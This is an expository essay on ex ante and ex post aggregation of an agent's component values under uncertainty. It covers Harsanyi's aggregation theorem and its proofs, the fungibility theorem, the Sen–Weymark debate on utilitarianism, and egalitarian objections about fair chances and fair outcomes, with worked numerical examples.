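# Ex ante and ex post aggregation of an agent's component values under uncertainty

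## Two ways of combining values under uncertainty

In decision theory and welfare economics, ex ante and ex post aggregation are two procedures for evaluating an uncertain option on behalf of several values or several people. Ex ante aggregation first works out how good the option is expected to be by each value or for each person, then combines those expectations. Ex post aggregation first judges each possible outcome for all the values or people together, then averages those judgements. Because the steps come in a different order, the two procedures can disagree about which option is best.

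Economists developed the distinction for combining the interests of different people in a society, but the mathematics doesn't require separate people. A person choosing between jobs may care about income and free time, and has to weigh them without knowing how either job will turn out. Such a person is an *internally plural agent*, a single agent that combines several *components* when making choices. Each component is a value or sub-agent with its own utility function and possibly its own beliefs.

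### States, prospects and utilities

Suppose an agent has two components, an interest in income (A) and an interest in free time (B), and is deciding whether to leave a secure job for one at a young firm.

A *state* of the world is one way things could turn out, described in as much detail as matters to the choice. Here there are two: the firm thrives or the firm fails. A *prospect* is an option whose outcome depends on which state is actual. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks sunshine and rain equally likely. Taking an umbrella to work is the prospect of staying dry for sure, and leaving it at home is the prospect of equal chances of getting wet and staying dry. Formally, a prospect is a list with one outcome for each state. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, take this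 definition from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory leaves probabilities out of the description of a prospect and derives them from the agent's preferences. Two components can therefore assign different *probabilities*, meaning degrees of belief, to the states when they evaluate the same prospect.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the component ranks higher. The numbers must also represent the component's preferences between gambles. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we assign these utilities of 1 and 0. If that person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a 70 per cent chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), then a strawberry has utility 0.7. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, because multiplying all of a component's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change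 the preferences they represent.

The *weight* of a component is the number that multiplies its utility in a weighted sum. Doubling component A's utilities and halving its weight leaves the sum unchanged, so "equal weights" means nothing until the components' utilities are on a common scale.

The *expected utility* of a prospect is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the outcome in that state. Saying that a component "expects to do better" under one prospect than another means only that its expected utility is higher under the first. Expected utility theory rests on four axioms, and *independence* causes most of the difficulties in this subject. Under independence, mixing the same third prospect into two others does not change which of the two is preferred. An agent that prefers the young firm to the secure job must also prefer a coin toss between the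 young firm and a year abroad to a coin toss between the secure job and a year abroad.

*Ex ante Pareto* is the unanimity principle that if every component expects to do better under one prospect than under another, the first prospect is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a slightly stronger version, which requires only that some component expects to do better and none expects to do worse. Mongin and Pivato compare ex ante Pareto with an ex post principle, which applies unanimity only to outcomes, state by state, and so doesn't use the components' probabilities.

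### The two formulas

Write $X$ for a prospect, $u_i$ for the utility function of component $i$, and $E_i$ for an expectation that uses component $i$'s own probabilities. With $n$ components, the ex ante value of $X$ is

$$F\big(E_1[u_1(X)],\ \ldots,\ E_n[u_n(X)]\big).$$

Each component contributes one number, its expected utility, and the combining rule $F$ turns the $n$ numbers into an overall score. The ex post value is

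$$E_0\big[G(u_1(X),\ \ldots,\ u_n(X))\big].$$

In ex post aggregation, the agent first uses the combining rule $G$ to score each state from all the components' utilities in that state. It then averages the scores with its own probabilities, $E_0$.

The name "ex post" can mislead, because an agent that uses the ex post formula still chooses before it knows which state is actual. It judges each outcome as if the state were already known, then weights each judgement by the probability of that state.

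Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, takes $E_0$ to be the evaluator's best estimate, which other people's beliefs may already have influenced. The economist Peter Hammond allows that the evaluator could also build $E_0$ directly from the individuals' probabilities. This is *belief pooling*, which means forming one probability distribution from several, for example by a weighted average.

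Hammond did much to sharpen the contrast, but he did not claim to have invented it. In Mongin (2019), *Interview of Peter J. Hammond*, he recalls that James Mirrlees introduced him to the idea at Oxford. Mirrlees credited Peter Diamond, who adopted the ex ante approach in a 1967 paper on the stock market but called the ex post one an interesting alternative in a footnote. Starr (1973), in *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty*, instead credits Jacques Drèze, for a paper presented in Rome in 1965. Starr was concerned that a market can distribute risks perfectly when judged by the satisfaction people anticipate, yet do badly when judged by the satisfaction they eventually get. Hammond (1981), in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty*, and in two book chapters soon afterwards, emphasized the conflict between the approaches and supported the ex post one.

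The same two formulas appear more recently in reinforcement learning, where engineers train a program by giving it numerical rewards. When a program has several objectives, each action earns a list of rewards, one per objective. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses $R$ for the list of total rewards and $u$ for the rule that combines them. It distinguishes $u(E[R])$, the "scalarized expected return", from $E[u(R)]$, the "expected scalarized return". These are, respectively, the ex ante and ex post formulas for one agent with one set of probabilities.

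*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third method, which applies the combining rule to the rewards at each time step and then sums the results. The difference matters for ex post aggregation generally, because the formula is ambiguous unless it is clear what the agent counts as a complete outcome. For example, someone who wants a balance of work and leisure could judge each week or a whole career. Ten hard years followed by ten easy ones may look balanced over the career, even though almost none of the individual weeks were balanced.

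### When the two agree

Suppose that every component and the agent itself use the same probabilities, so that all the expectations are one expectation $E$. Suppose also that $F$ and $G$ are the same weighted sum, with fixed weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$. Then

$$\sum_i w_i\,E[u_i(X)] \;=\; E\Big[\sum_i w_i\,u_i(X)\Big].$$

The left side is the ex ante value and the right side is the ex post value. They are equal for every prospect because an expectation is a weighted sum over states, and the order of summation doesn't matter, just as a table has the same total whether one adds up the rows or the columns first. In utilitarian terms, as Fleurbaey puts it, maximising the sum of expected utilities is the same as maximising the expected sum.

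In the job example, suppose the firm thrives with probability 0.6, and income has weight 2 and free time weight 1. If the firm thrives, the new job has a utility of 10 for A and 2 for B. If the firm fails, the job has a utility of 0 for A and 7 for B.

- Ex ante: A expects $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, and B expects $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 7 = 4$. The weighted sum is $2 \times 6 + 4 = 16$.
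- Ex post: the outcome scores $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ if the firm thrives and $0 + 7 = 7$ if it fails. The average is $0.6 \times 22 + 0.4 \times 7 = 16$.

An agent that adds in this way never has to choose between the two procedures. John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem derives the weighted sum from ex ante Pareto and the axioms of expected utility.

The weighted sum produces this agreement because it leaves out much about how utilities are spread. An example has three prospects, P, Q and R, and two equally likely states.

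| Prospect | Component | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Q | B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| R | A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| R | B | 1 | 0 | ½ |

In P, component A is satisfied in every state. In Q, exactly one component is satisfied, and which one depends on the state. In R, either both are satisfied or neither is. The scores below give each component a weight of 1.

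| Prospect | Ex ante: sum of expected utilities | Sum in state 1 | Sum in state 2 | Ex post: expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | ½ + ½ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | ½ + ½ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Both methods give all three cases a value of 1. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, presents the same three cases for two people, Ann and Bob, and credits the comparison to the philosopher John Broome and to Ben-Porath and colleagues.

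Changing the combining rule would separate some of these prospects but not others. Q and R give A and B the same expected utilities, so every ex ante rule must rank Q and R equally. P and Q both give one component 1 and the other 0 in every state, so every ex post rule that treats A and B alike must rank P and Q equally. Whether an agent should care about either difference is a question about fairness between components.

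### Where they come apart

The identity needed a weighted sum, shared probabilities and fixed weights. Drop any of these and it can fail.

Kim and colleagues work through a small problem in which the agent has two objectives and three available actions. They combine the objectives by summing the logarithms of the two total rewards. Ranking by that sum is the same as ranking by the product of the totals, so the rule favours balanced totals. Totals of 9 and 1 for the first action, 4 and 4 for the second, and 1 and 9 for the third reproduce their figures.

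An ex ante agent does best by tossing a coin between the two lopsided actions. Its expected totals are then 5 and 5, for a score of log 25, while the balanced action scores log 16. An ex post agent takes the balanced action, because the coin toss always ends in a lopsided result worth log 9, and the agent gives no credit for the chance that the toss could have gone the other way. An agent that adds the totals picks either lopsided action, which scores 10, over the balanced action, which scores 8. All three agents use the same probabilities, and the ex ante and ex post agents also use the same combining rule.

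The ex post agent in this example also has to keep track of what it has already gained. If it starts with 2 on the first objective, the balanced action ends at 6 and 4, with a product of 24. The action that favours the second objective ends at 3 and 9, with a product of 27, so it is now the better choice. Under a weighted sum, a head start adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the comparison. Agents can also apply non-linear functions both before and after taking expectations. Kim and colleagues also study rules of this kind, which transform each outcome, take expectations, and then combine the expectations non-linearly.

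Differences in belief make the ex ante and ex post values differ even when the rule is a plain sum. Suppose the job example now describes a couple deciding together, where A cares about income and B about free time. The utilities and weights are as before, but B thinks the firm has only a 0.4 chance of thriving. A still expects 6. B now expects $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 7 = 5$, because B prefers the outcome in which the firm fails. The ex ante value of the new job rises to 17. If the couple's joint estimate is still 0.6, the ex post value stays at 16. A secure job worth 5 to A and 6.5 to B scores 16.5 either way, so the couple should take the new job under the ex ante formula but keep the secure one under the ex post formula.

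No single joint probability can make the ex post sum match the ex ante sum for all prospects, though one can work for a single prospect. In the ex ante sum, A's utilities in the two states have coefficients 1.2 and 0.8, a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, while B's have coefficients 0.4 and 0.6. An ex post weighted sum multiplies both components' utilities by the same probability in each state, so the joint probability of thriving would have to be 0.6 to match A's coefficients and 0.4 to match B's. Changing the weights does not help, because a weight scales both of a component's coefficients by the same factor.

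This reasoning, which Mongin and Pivato give in general form, has one exception. If A and B have the same utility function and differ only in their beliefs, regrouping the terms state by state shows that the ex ante sum equals an ex post value computed with averaged probabilities. With weights of 2 and 1, the averaged probability that the firm thrives would be $(2 \times 0.6 + 0.4)/3$, or about 0.53.

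The weights may also change over time. If an agent acts in stages and its components began with different beliefs, some components will predict its observations better than others. A plan that is optimal by the ex ante formula gives the better predictors more weight as the evidence comes in. An agent that keeps judging outcomes by the original weights will eventually want to depart from that plan.

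## The case for a fixed weighted sum

Weights shift with the evidence only when components start out with different beliefs. If the components share the same probabilities, there is a strong argument for choosing the weights once and keeping them. The economist John Harsanyi developed the core of this argument in the 1950s, and a later geometric argument supports a similar conclusion from weaker premises.

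### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was writing about a society and its members. Restated for an agent and its components, his aggregation theorem has three premises:

1. Each component's preferences between prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The whole agent's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
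3. If every component is indifferent between two prospects, so is the whole agent.

The prospects here are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with probabilities that everyone accepts. Take any utility functions $u_1, \ldots, u_n$ that represent the components' preferences between lotteries, and any such function $W$ for the whole agent. Then there are fixed numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ and $b$ such that, for every outcome $x$,

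$$W(x) = a_1u_1(x) + \cdots + a_nu_n(x) + b.$$

The constant $b$ never affects a comparison, so the agent ranks prospects by a weighted sum of the components' expected utilities.

Premise 3, known as Pareto indifference, allows weights of any sign. An agent that always wanted the opposite of what its only component wanted would satisfy it. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) also states the version with the stronger form of ex ante Pareto, which guarantees that positive weights exist. The weights may still not be unique. If component C's utility always equals A's plus B's, then weights of 1, 1 and 1 on A, B and C give the same totals as weights of 2, 2 and 0.

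### A proof in three steps

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with two people dividing fruit, but their proof works equally well for one person's interests in income (A) and free time (B). Each component's utility is scaled from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. $W(a, s)$ is the whole agent's utility when A has utility $a$ and B has utility $s$, scaled so that $W(0,0) = 0$ and $W(1,1) = 1$.

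**Step 1.** Compare two tosses of a fair coin. In the "together" toss, heads gives A utility $a$ and B utility $s$, and tails gives both 0. In the "apart" toss, heads gives A utility $a$ and B utility 0, and tails gives A utility 0 and B utility $s$. In both tosses, A's expected utility is $a/2$ and B's is $s/2$. Both components are indifferent between the tosses, so the whole agent must be too.

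**Step 2.** The whole agent maximises expected utility, so it values each toss at the average of the two results:

$$\tfrac12 W(a,s) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,s).$$

Since $W(0,0)$ is 0, this gives $W(a,s) = W(a,0) + W(0,s)$. The agent can value what each component gets separately and add the results.

**Step 3.** By the definition of utility, A is indifferent between having utility $a$ for certain and having a chance $a$ of its best outcome, with its worst outcome otherwise. If B gets 0 in every case, B is indifferent as well. The whole agent must therefore be indifferent, which means that $W(a,0) = a \times W(1,0)$. The same reasoning gives $W(0,s) = s \times W(0,1)$. Hence

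$$W(a,s) = W(1,0)\,a + W(0,1)\,s.$$

The weights are the values the agent places on two extreme outcomes. If it assigns 0.7 to the best income with the worst free time, it must assign 0.3 to the worst income with the best free time, because the two values must sum to $W(1,1) = 1$. A job with utility 0.6 for income and 0.5 for free time is then worth $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.57$.

Harsanyi's proof is different. According to Bench-Capon (2018), Harsanyi's Theorem IV establishes that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number multiplies the overall value by that number, and Theorem V gives the weighted sum. The proof also assumes that outcomes for different individuals can occur in any combination, which Harsanyi didn't state until 1992. The fruit proof makes the same assumption, since it uses outcomes in which one component gets something and the other gets its worst. Gustafsson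 and Kowalczyk consider the assumption harmless because ethics can consider cases that are merely logically possible. It is less obviously harmless for one agent's values, since some of them may be impossible to satisfy separately.

The theorem holds without it. In *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) gives a short proof for any finite set of outcomes. He treats a utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. If the whole agent's list isn't a weighted sum of the components' lists plus a constant, then part of it is at right angles to all of these. Shifting probability between outcomes in proportion to that part leaves every component's expected utility unchanged but raises the whole agent's, which contradicts premise 3.

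For example, suppose there are four equally likely outcomes: A and B are both satisfied, only A is, only B is, or neither is. Each component has utility 1 when satisfied and 0 otherwise. The agent scores an outcome by multiplying the two utilities, so the score is 1 if both are satisfied and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the probabilities of "both" and "neither" rise to 30 per cent each, while those of "only A" and "only B" fall to 20 per cent each. A and B each still have a 50 per cent chance of being satisfied, so both are indifferent to the change. The agent strictly prefers it, because its expected score rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

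Hänni suggests applying the theorem to cases such as a person who is uncertain between moral theories, but he doubts that it fits every whole made of parts. A human mind may have preferences that it doesn't hold on behalf of any of its parts. Such a preference violates premise 3, unless one counts it as another component.

### What another rule can cost

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that an agent's preference between two prospects can be harmful when every component is indifferent between them. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give a powerful AI the goals that humanity would have after reflection. According to the post, if such an AI obeys the expected-utility axioms but maximises anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities, it can choose an option that every person likes less than an available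 alternative.

Suppose the AI strictly prefers X to Y although every person is indifferent between them. We can mix into Y a small chance of something everyone wants, and into X an equal chance of something everyone likes less. Everyone now prefers the altered Y, but if the chance is small enough, the AI still prefers the altered X.

The loss can be large for the agent that multiplies utilities. Suppose option R gives an even chance that both components are satisfied or neither is. Option M gives a 10 per cent chance that both are satisfied, a 45 per cent chance that only A is, and a 45 per cent chance that only B is. Each component has a 55 per cent chance of satisfaction under M and 50 per cent under R, but the agent chooses R because its expected score is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for M.

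The post's author uses this argument against adding a term for equality to the AI's goals. The author argues that people value equality because they are averse to risk, and that their utility functions already include that aversion. One commenter pointed out that someone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can always reject a premise, and another asked how often the bad choice would come up. The author answered that a special rule making the AI choose whatever is best in expectation for everyone would be tempting, but that an AI with this rule would violate the expected-utility axioms.

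The argument is strong against an agent that accepts both expected utility theory and ex ante Pareto, because only a fixed weighted sum is compatible with both, but it is weaker against an agent that doubts ex ante Pareto. The multiplying agent can defend choosing R because M has a 90 per cent chance of satisfying one component and leaving the other with nothing.

### The geometric argument

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole agent already maximises expected utility. It doesn't explain why a person who is torn between several values, and has no settled way to trade them off, should do the same. *A fungibility theorem*, another forum post, offers a reason, using a result its author credits to an earlier post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong.

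In the post's setup, the reader lists everything they care about, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. A *policy* is a plan for the rest of the reader's life that specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Each policy has an expected utility for each value on the list, so one can plot it as a point with one coordinate per value.

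Policies can be mixed at random. If someone follows policy $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and policy $q$ otherwise, the expected utility for each value $i$ is

$$\alpha V_i(p) + (1-\alpha)V_i(q),$$

where $V_i(p)$ is the expected utility of $p$ for value $i$. The mixture lies on the straight line between the two original points. A set that contains the whole line between any two of its points is *convex*, so random mixing makes the set of achievable points convex.

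Its upper boundary consists of the Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another. By the fungibility theorem, every such policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected utilities with non-negative weights.

With two values, the proof is easy to picture. For any point on the upper boundary, the points that are better for both values lie above it and to its right, and no policy reaches them. The achievable points and these better points are both convex sets, and they don't overlap, so a straight line can be drawn between them. The line passes through the boundary point. For some choice of weights, every point on the line has the same weighted sum, and no achievable point has a higher one. The weights can't be negative, because the region of better points extends without limit upwards and to the right.

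Suppose three career plans give income and free time expected utilities of (10, 2), (8, 6) and (3, 9). With equal weights the totals are 12, 14 and 12, so the second plan is best. It remains best if the weight on income is between 0.6 and 2 times the weight on free time. The ratio of the weights is the rate at which the person should trade one value for the other. If income has 1.5 times the weight of free time, the person should give up at most 1.5 units of free-time utility for one unit of income utility.

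An agent that doesn't maximise any weighted sum therefore follows a policy that isn't Pareto optimal, meaning it could do better by one of its values without doing worse by any other. This is a reason to adopt some weighted sum, even for someone who sees no appeal in the axioms of expected utility theory.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objected that an agent can make a Pareto-optimal choice from every set of options without using the same weights each time. His example was the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose the parties get nothing without an agreement, and consider two menus:

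| Menu | Achievable utilities for A and B | Bargaining choice | Choice with fixed weights of 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A's plus B's equals 10 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 0 |
| Two | Twice A's plus B's equals 10 | 2.5 and 5 | 0 and 10 |
| Average, if each menu is equally likely | | 3.75 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

The bargaining choice corresponds to equal weights on menu one and to weights of 2 and 1 on menu two. Each choice is Pareto optimal on its own menu. But before the agent knows which menu it will face, fixed weights give A more and B no less. A commenter replied more generally that a procedure that doesn't maximise a weighted sum may be optimal for each menu but not as a policy for all of them.

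Wei Dai argued that Pareto optimality alone doesn't show that an agent should replace a bargaining procedure with a weighted sum. The right weights depend on how likely the agent thinks each menu is, so no single weighted sum reproduces the bargaining procedure in all circumstances. An addendum to the post accepts the related point that whether a policy is an improvement depends on the agent's beliefs, and that it isn't clear whether to use its current beliefs or its earlier ones.

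The table supports fixed weights more strongly for an agent that can commit to a policy in advance than for one that has already reached menu one, where fixed weights would leave B with nothing.

### Choosing weights and breaking ties

Neither theorem supplies the weights. In Harsanyi's theorem, they follow from the whole agent's preferences, which the theorem takes as given. The geometric argument allows any nonnegative weights, and each choice picks out a different part of the boundary.

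Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that different observers could weight the same individuals differently. As Mongin and Pivato recount, he later proposed choosing the individuals' utility scales so that all the weights are equal. This is always possible because the unit of each scale is arbitrary, but the theorem does not make the resulting scales a fair basis for comparison.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which swapping people's levels of well-being makes an outcome neither better nor worse. Together with the theorem, this principle puts everyone's utilities on one scale, but it requires that levels of well-being can be compared between people. To apply it to income and free time, an agent would first have to decide which level of income matches which level of free time, and that is much of what the weights were meant to settle.

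Harsanyi argued that an agent who chooses on behalf of several people must act as if it had compared their utilities. He saw this as similar to how an agent whose choices satisfy the axioms of rationality must act as if it assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when it has little evidence.

Weights can also leave a choice undecided. In the career example, if income has exactly twice the weight of free time, the plans with (10, 2) and (8, 6) both score 22, and so does every random mixture of them. The boundary between these two points is flat, so the weighted sum can't favour any point along it.

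A commenter on the post about CEV gives a starker case. One agent gains a unit of utility only if at least 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another only if at least 90 per cent becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so both would do better by building a joint successor that gives each a 50 per cent chance. But a successor that weights their utilities unequally will serve the favoured agent, and one that weights them equally is indifferent between tossing a coin and serving either agent outright. A dispute about how merged agents should divide a cake depends on a similar tie.

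The two agents could toss the coin first and then build a successor that serves only the winner, which gives each of them the right expected utility. The commenter found this unsatisfying because the agents have to choose the fair mixture themselves and the successor's goals don't reflect their joint preference for that mixture.

### Does the sum measure anything ethical?

Harsanyi believed he had given a new foundation to utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles. The economist Amartya Sen objected that they involve "no independent concept of individual utilities", so their sum need not be a sum of well-being.

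Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, which makes everyone cautious about gambles with well-being. Two people could have 5 units each, or one could have 10 and the other 0. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but the sum of utilities is about 4.47 for the equal outcome and 3.16 for the unequal one. An agent that satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises would therefore prefer the equal outcome. This preference is a form of *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

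The economist John Weymark made the objection more precise in 1991, in a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote. If a utility function represents someone's preferences, then so does its cube, or any other function that puts prospects in the same order. The theorem produces a plain sum only because economists choose the representation in which the value of a gamble is its expected utility. With another representation, the same social ranking would have a different formula. Weymark concluded that the sum has no ethical significance of its own.

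Fleurbaey and Mongin reply with the independent concept that Sen wanted. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, $h_1 + \cdots + h_n$. The only assumption they make about each person's well-being, $h_i$, is that it ranks riskless outcomes in the same order as that person's preferences. Their key assumption is that the utilitarian can extend the ranking by total well-being to lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference.

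Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the utilitarian too, so the utilitarian must rank riskless outcomes by a weighted sum of the $u_i$ as well as by the plain sum of the $h_i$. If people's levels of well-being can vary continuously and independently, these sums give the same ranking only if each $u_i$ is a positive multiple of $h_i$ plus a constant. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises therefore also maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

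In the square-root case, a utilitarian is indifferent between well-being levels of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). A weighted sum of square roots ranks the two unequal outcomes equally only if the weights are equal, and it then ranks (5, 5) above both. Therefore, no extension of the utilitarian's ranking to lotteries can satisfy the premises, so Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption excludes this case.

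Their reply succeeds only if people's preferences are neutral towards risk in well-being. Someone with such preferences would be indifferent between keeping a moderate amount of well-being and taking an even chance of doubling it or losing it all, which the philosopher John Broome finds implausible at first sight. Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that Harsanyi could not consistently reject their assumption, and say they know of no other utilitarian who would. They acknowledge that one can still avoid the conclusion by rejecting the expected-utility axioms or the Pareto condition, and they do not show that the weights are equal.

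Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi differently in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" had no settled numerical meaning. People could say that one life went better than another, but no fact determined whether the difference was twice as large as some other difference. If so, Harsanyi was free to define that meaning using preferences between gambles, and the dispute is largely about words. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse noticed, but he does not accept that their proposal rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

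An internally plural agent can use a weighted sum without deciding whether the sum measures well-being. It should still be careful about what the numbers mean, because a component's utility function reflects its attitude to risk and also determines how much an extra gain for that component counts in the sum compared with gains for others.

### Where the proof can fail

The proof with two coin tosses requires A and B to assign the same probabilities. Suppose A thinks the coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and B thinks it has a 0.4 chance. A expects $0.6a$ from either toss, because A wins on heads in both. But B expects $0.4s$ from the "together" toss and $0.6s$ from the "apart" toss, so B is no longer indifferent and step 1 fails. When the components' beliefs differ, premises like Harsanyi's generally contradict one another.

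Step 2 applies the expected-utility axioms, including independence, to the whole agent. A coin toss is then worth the average of its two results, so the toss itself can add nothing. The economist Peter Diamond rejected independence because it leaves out the value of a toss that gives each person a fair chance.

Step 1 also assumes that the Pareto principle applies to expectations. The two tosses differ only in whether A and B gain together or separately, and under Pareto indifference the whole agent must ignore that difference. Some philosophers and economists therefore accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for uncertain prospects.

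## Egalitarian objections: fair chances and fair outcomes

A weighted sum with equal weights gives the same value to P, which always satisfies A alone, Q, which satisfies A or B on the toss of a coin, and R, which satisfies both or neither on the toss of a coin. Egalitarians think these prospects differ in fairness, but they disagree about how. Some prefer Q to P because Q gives B a chance. Others see no improvement in Q, since one component still ends up with nothing, and prefer R, where A and B always end up equal. Each view requires rejecting one of Harsanyi's premises, independence for those who value fair chances and ex ante Pareto for those who value fair outcomes.

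### Fair chances

Diamond made his objection in a two-page 1967 comment on Harsanyi's theorem. As Mongin and Pivato present it, an observer can either give a benefit to A for certain or toss a coin to decide whether A or B receives it. Diamond thought the observer should toss the coin because doing so gives B a "fair shake". The economist Robert Strotz had already used similar examples to argue that the idea of a just income distribution leads to a paradox.

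To see the conflict with independence, let P* be the mirror image of P, in which B is satisfied in every state and A in none. An observer who treats A and B alike is indifferent between P and P*. Under independence, the observer must then be indifferent between an even chance of P or P*, which is Q, and an even chance of P or P, which is P. So anyone who treats A and B alike but prefers Q to P violates independence.

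One rule that agrees with Diamond adds the square roots of the components' expected utilities:

$$\sqrt{E[u_A]} + \sqrt{E[u_B]}.$$

P scores $\sqrt{1} + \sqrt{0} = 1$, while Q scores $\sqrt{1/2} + \sqrt{1/2}$, or about 1.41. R also scores about 1.41. The square root is a *concave* function, meaning it rises more and more slowly, so an increase in a component's expected utility adds more to the score when that utility is low. Any increase still raises the score, so the rule satisfies ex ante Pareto.

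Harsanyi replied in 1975 that an observer should meet the ordinary standards of rationality, including independence. Sen answered that Diamond's example puts those standards in question. Harsanyi also argued that P is not as unfair as it looks, because a "great lottery of life" has already decided which person is A and which is B. Mongin and Pivato think this second reply is deeper, but that one can resist it by treating a lottery over who someone will be differently from a lottery over what will happen to them.

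Valuing fair chances has a less obvious drawback. Fleurbaey imagines a coming climate change that will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either result would make the distribution of well-being much worse. If everyone's expected utility stays the same, a rule based only on expected utilities implies that the uncertain change is harmless, even though the same rule implies that either result would be a disaster.

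The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico give a sharper example of the conflict, which Mongin and Pivato repeat. One option gives A 3 and B 1 for certain. The other is a coin toss that gives 4 to one of them and 0 to the other. Under the square-root rule, the certain option scores about 2.73 and the coin toss about 2.83, because each component's expected value from the toss is 2. Once the coin has landed, either result scores only $\sqrt{4} + \sqrt{0} = 2$. An agent that follows the rule therefore chooses the coin toss knowing that it will rank the result below the option it turned down. This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. Many theorists who doubt independence still accept statewise dominance.

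### Tossing the coin again

Suppose the agent tosses the coin in Q and A wins. A now expects 1 and B expects 0, as in P, so the score has fallen to 1, while a new toss would score 1.41. If the agent applies the rule afresh each time, it will want to toss again whoever wins, and neither component will ever receive the benefit.

The agent would even accept a smaller benefit in order to toss again. If a new toss reduced the benefit from 1 to $p$, each component's expected benefit would be $p/2$ and the toss would score $\sqrt{2p}$. This is more than 1 whenever $p$ is more than a half, so the agent would give up almost half the benefit to replace A's win with another toss. If every toss used up a tenth of the remaining benefit, about 35 per cent would be left after ten tosses.

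In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defends a preference for tossing the coin once. He imagines a mother who has one present and two children. She would rather draw lots than give the present to either child outright, and she has no reason to draw again afterwards, because the loser has already had a fair chance. Machina says that a risk someone has borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", but is still relevant. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal also let decisions depend on the past. They would compute the components' expected utilities at the relevant time and not recompute them after the toss.

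This answer stops the endless tossing, but it gives up what decision theorists call *consequentialism*, the assumption that an agent facing a choice should ignore how it got there. It also requires some way of deciding which past chances count. If A gets the benefit because of an accident of birth, one could say that A and B had equal chances before they were born, as in Harsanyi's lottery of life. Counting such chances would excuse almost any inequality.

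Gustafsson, in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, argues that rules like the square-root rule do not really secure the advantage of satisfying ex ante Pareto. The following example has the same structure as his. A coin toss determines which of two choices the agent will face:

| Coin | Equal option (A, B) | Unequal option (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 9, 9 | 20, 0 |
| Tails | 9, 9 | 0, 20 |

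After the toss no uncertainty remains, and the square-root rule favours the equal option in both cases, by 6 to about 4.47. But before the toss, always taking the unequal option has an expected value of 10 for each of A and B, while taking the equal option, as the agent will, has an expected value of only 9. No single choice violates ex ante Pareto, but together the choices form a plan that is worse in expectation for both components. Gustafsson shows that one can construct such a case for any strictly concave function.

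An agent that takes past chances into account could avoid this result by choosing a plan before the toss and keeping to it. The square-root rule would then favour the unequal plan, by 6.32 to 6. Gustafsson calls this approach *resolute* and objects that the moment for evaluating plans is arbitrary. If that moment is each agent's first choice, the problem recurs when one person would choose after heads and another after tails. If it is the beginning of time, the agent needs everyone's expected well-being at that point, including that of people who might never have existed, and it isn't clear that they had any.

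He also objects that, after heads, a resolute agent knowingly gives A 11 more units and B 9 fewer, which leaves B with nothing. The agent therefore fails to give priority to the worse off. This objection is serious for a prioritarian, but it matters less to someone who shares Diamond's concern with fair chances, because B did have an equal chance of getting the 20. Both still face the difficulty of choosing a starting point.

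### Fair outcomes

People who prefer R to Q care about the components' final utilities. A simple rule of this kind is to score each outcome as the total utility minus half the gap between the components' utilities, then average the scores over the states. Every outcome of P and Q scores $1 - \tfrac12 = 0.5$. R scores 2 if both components are satisfied and 0 if neither is, for an average of 1.

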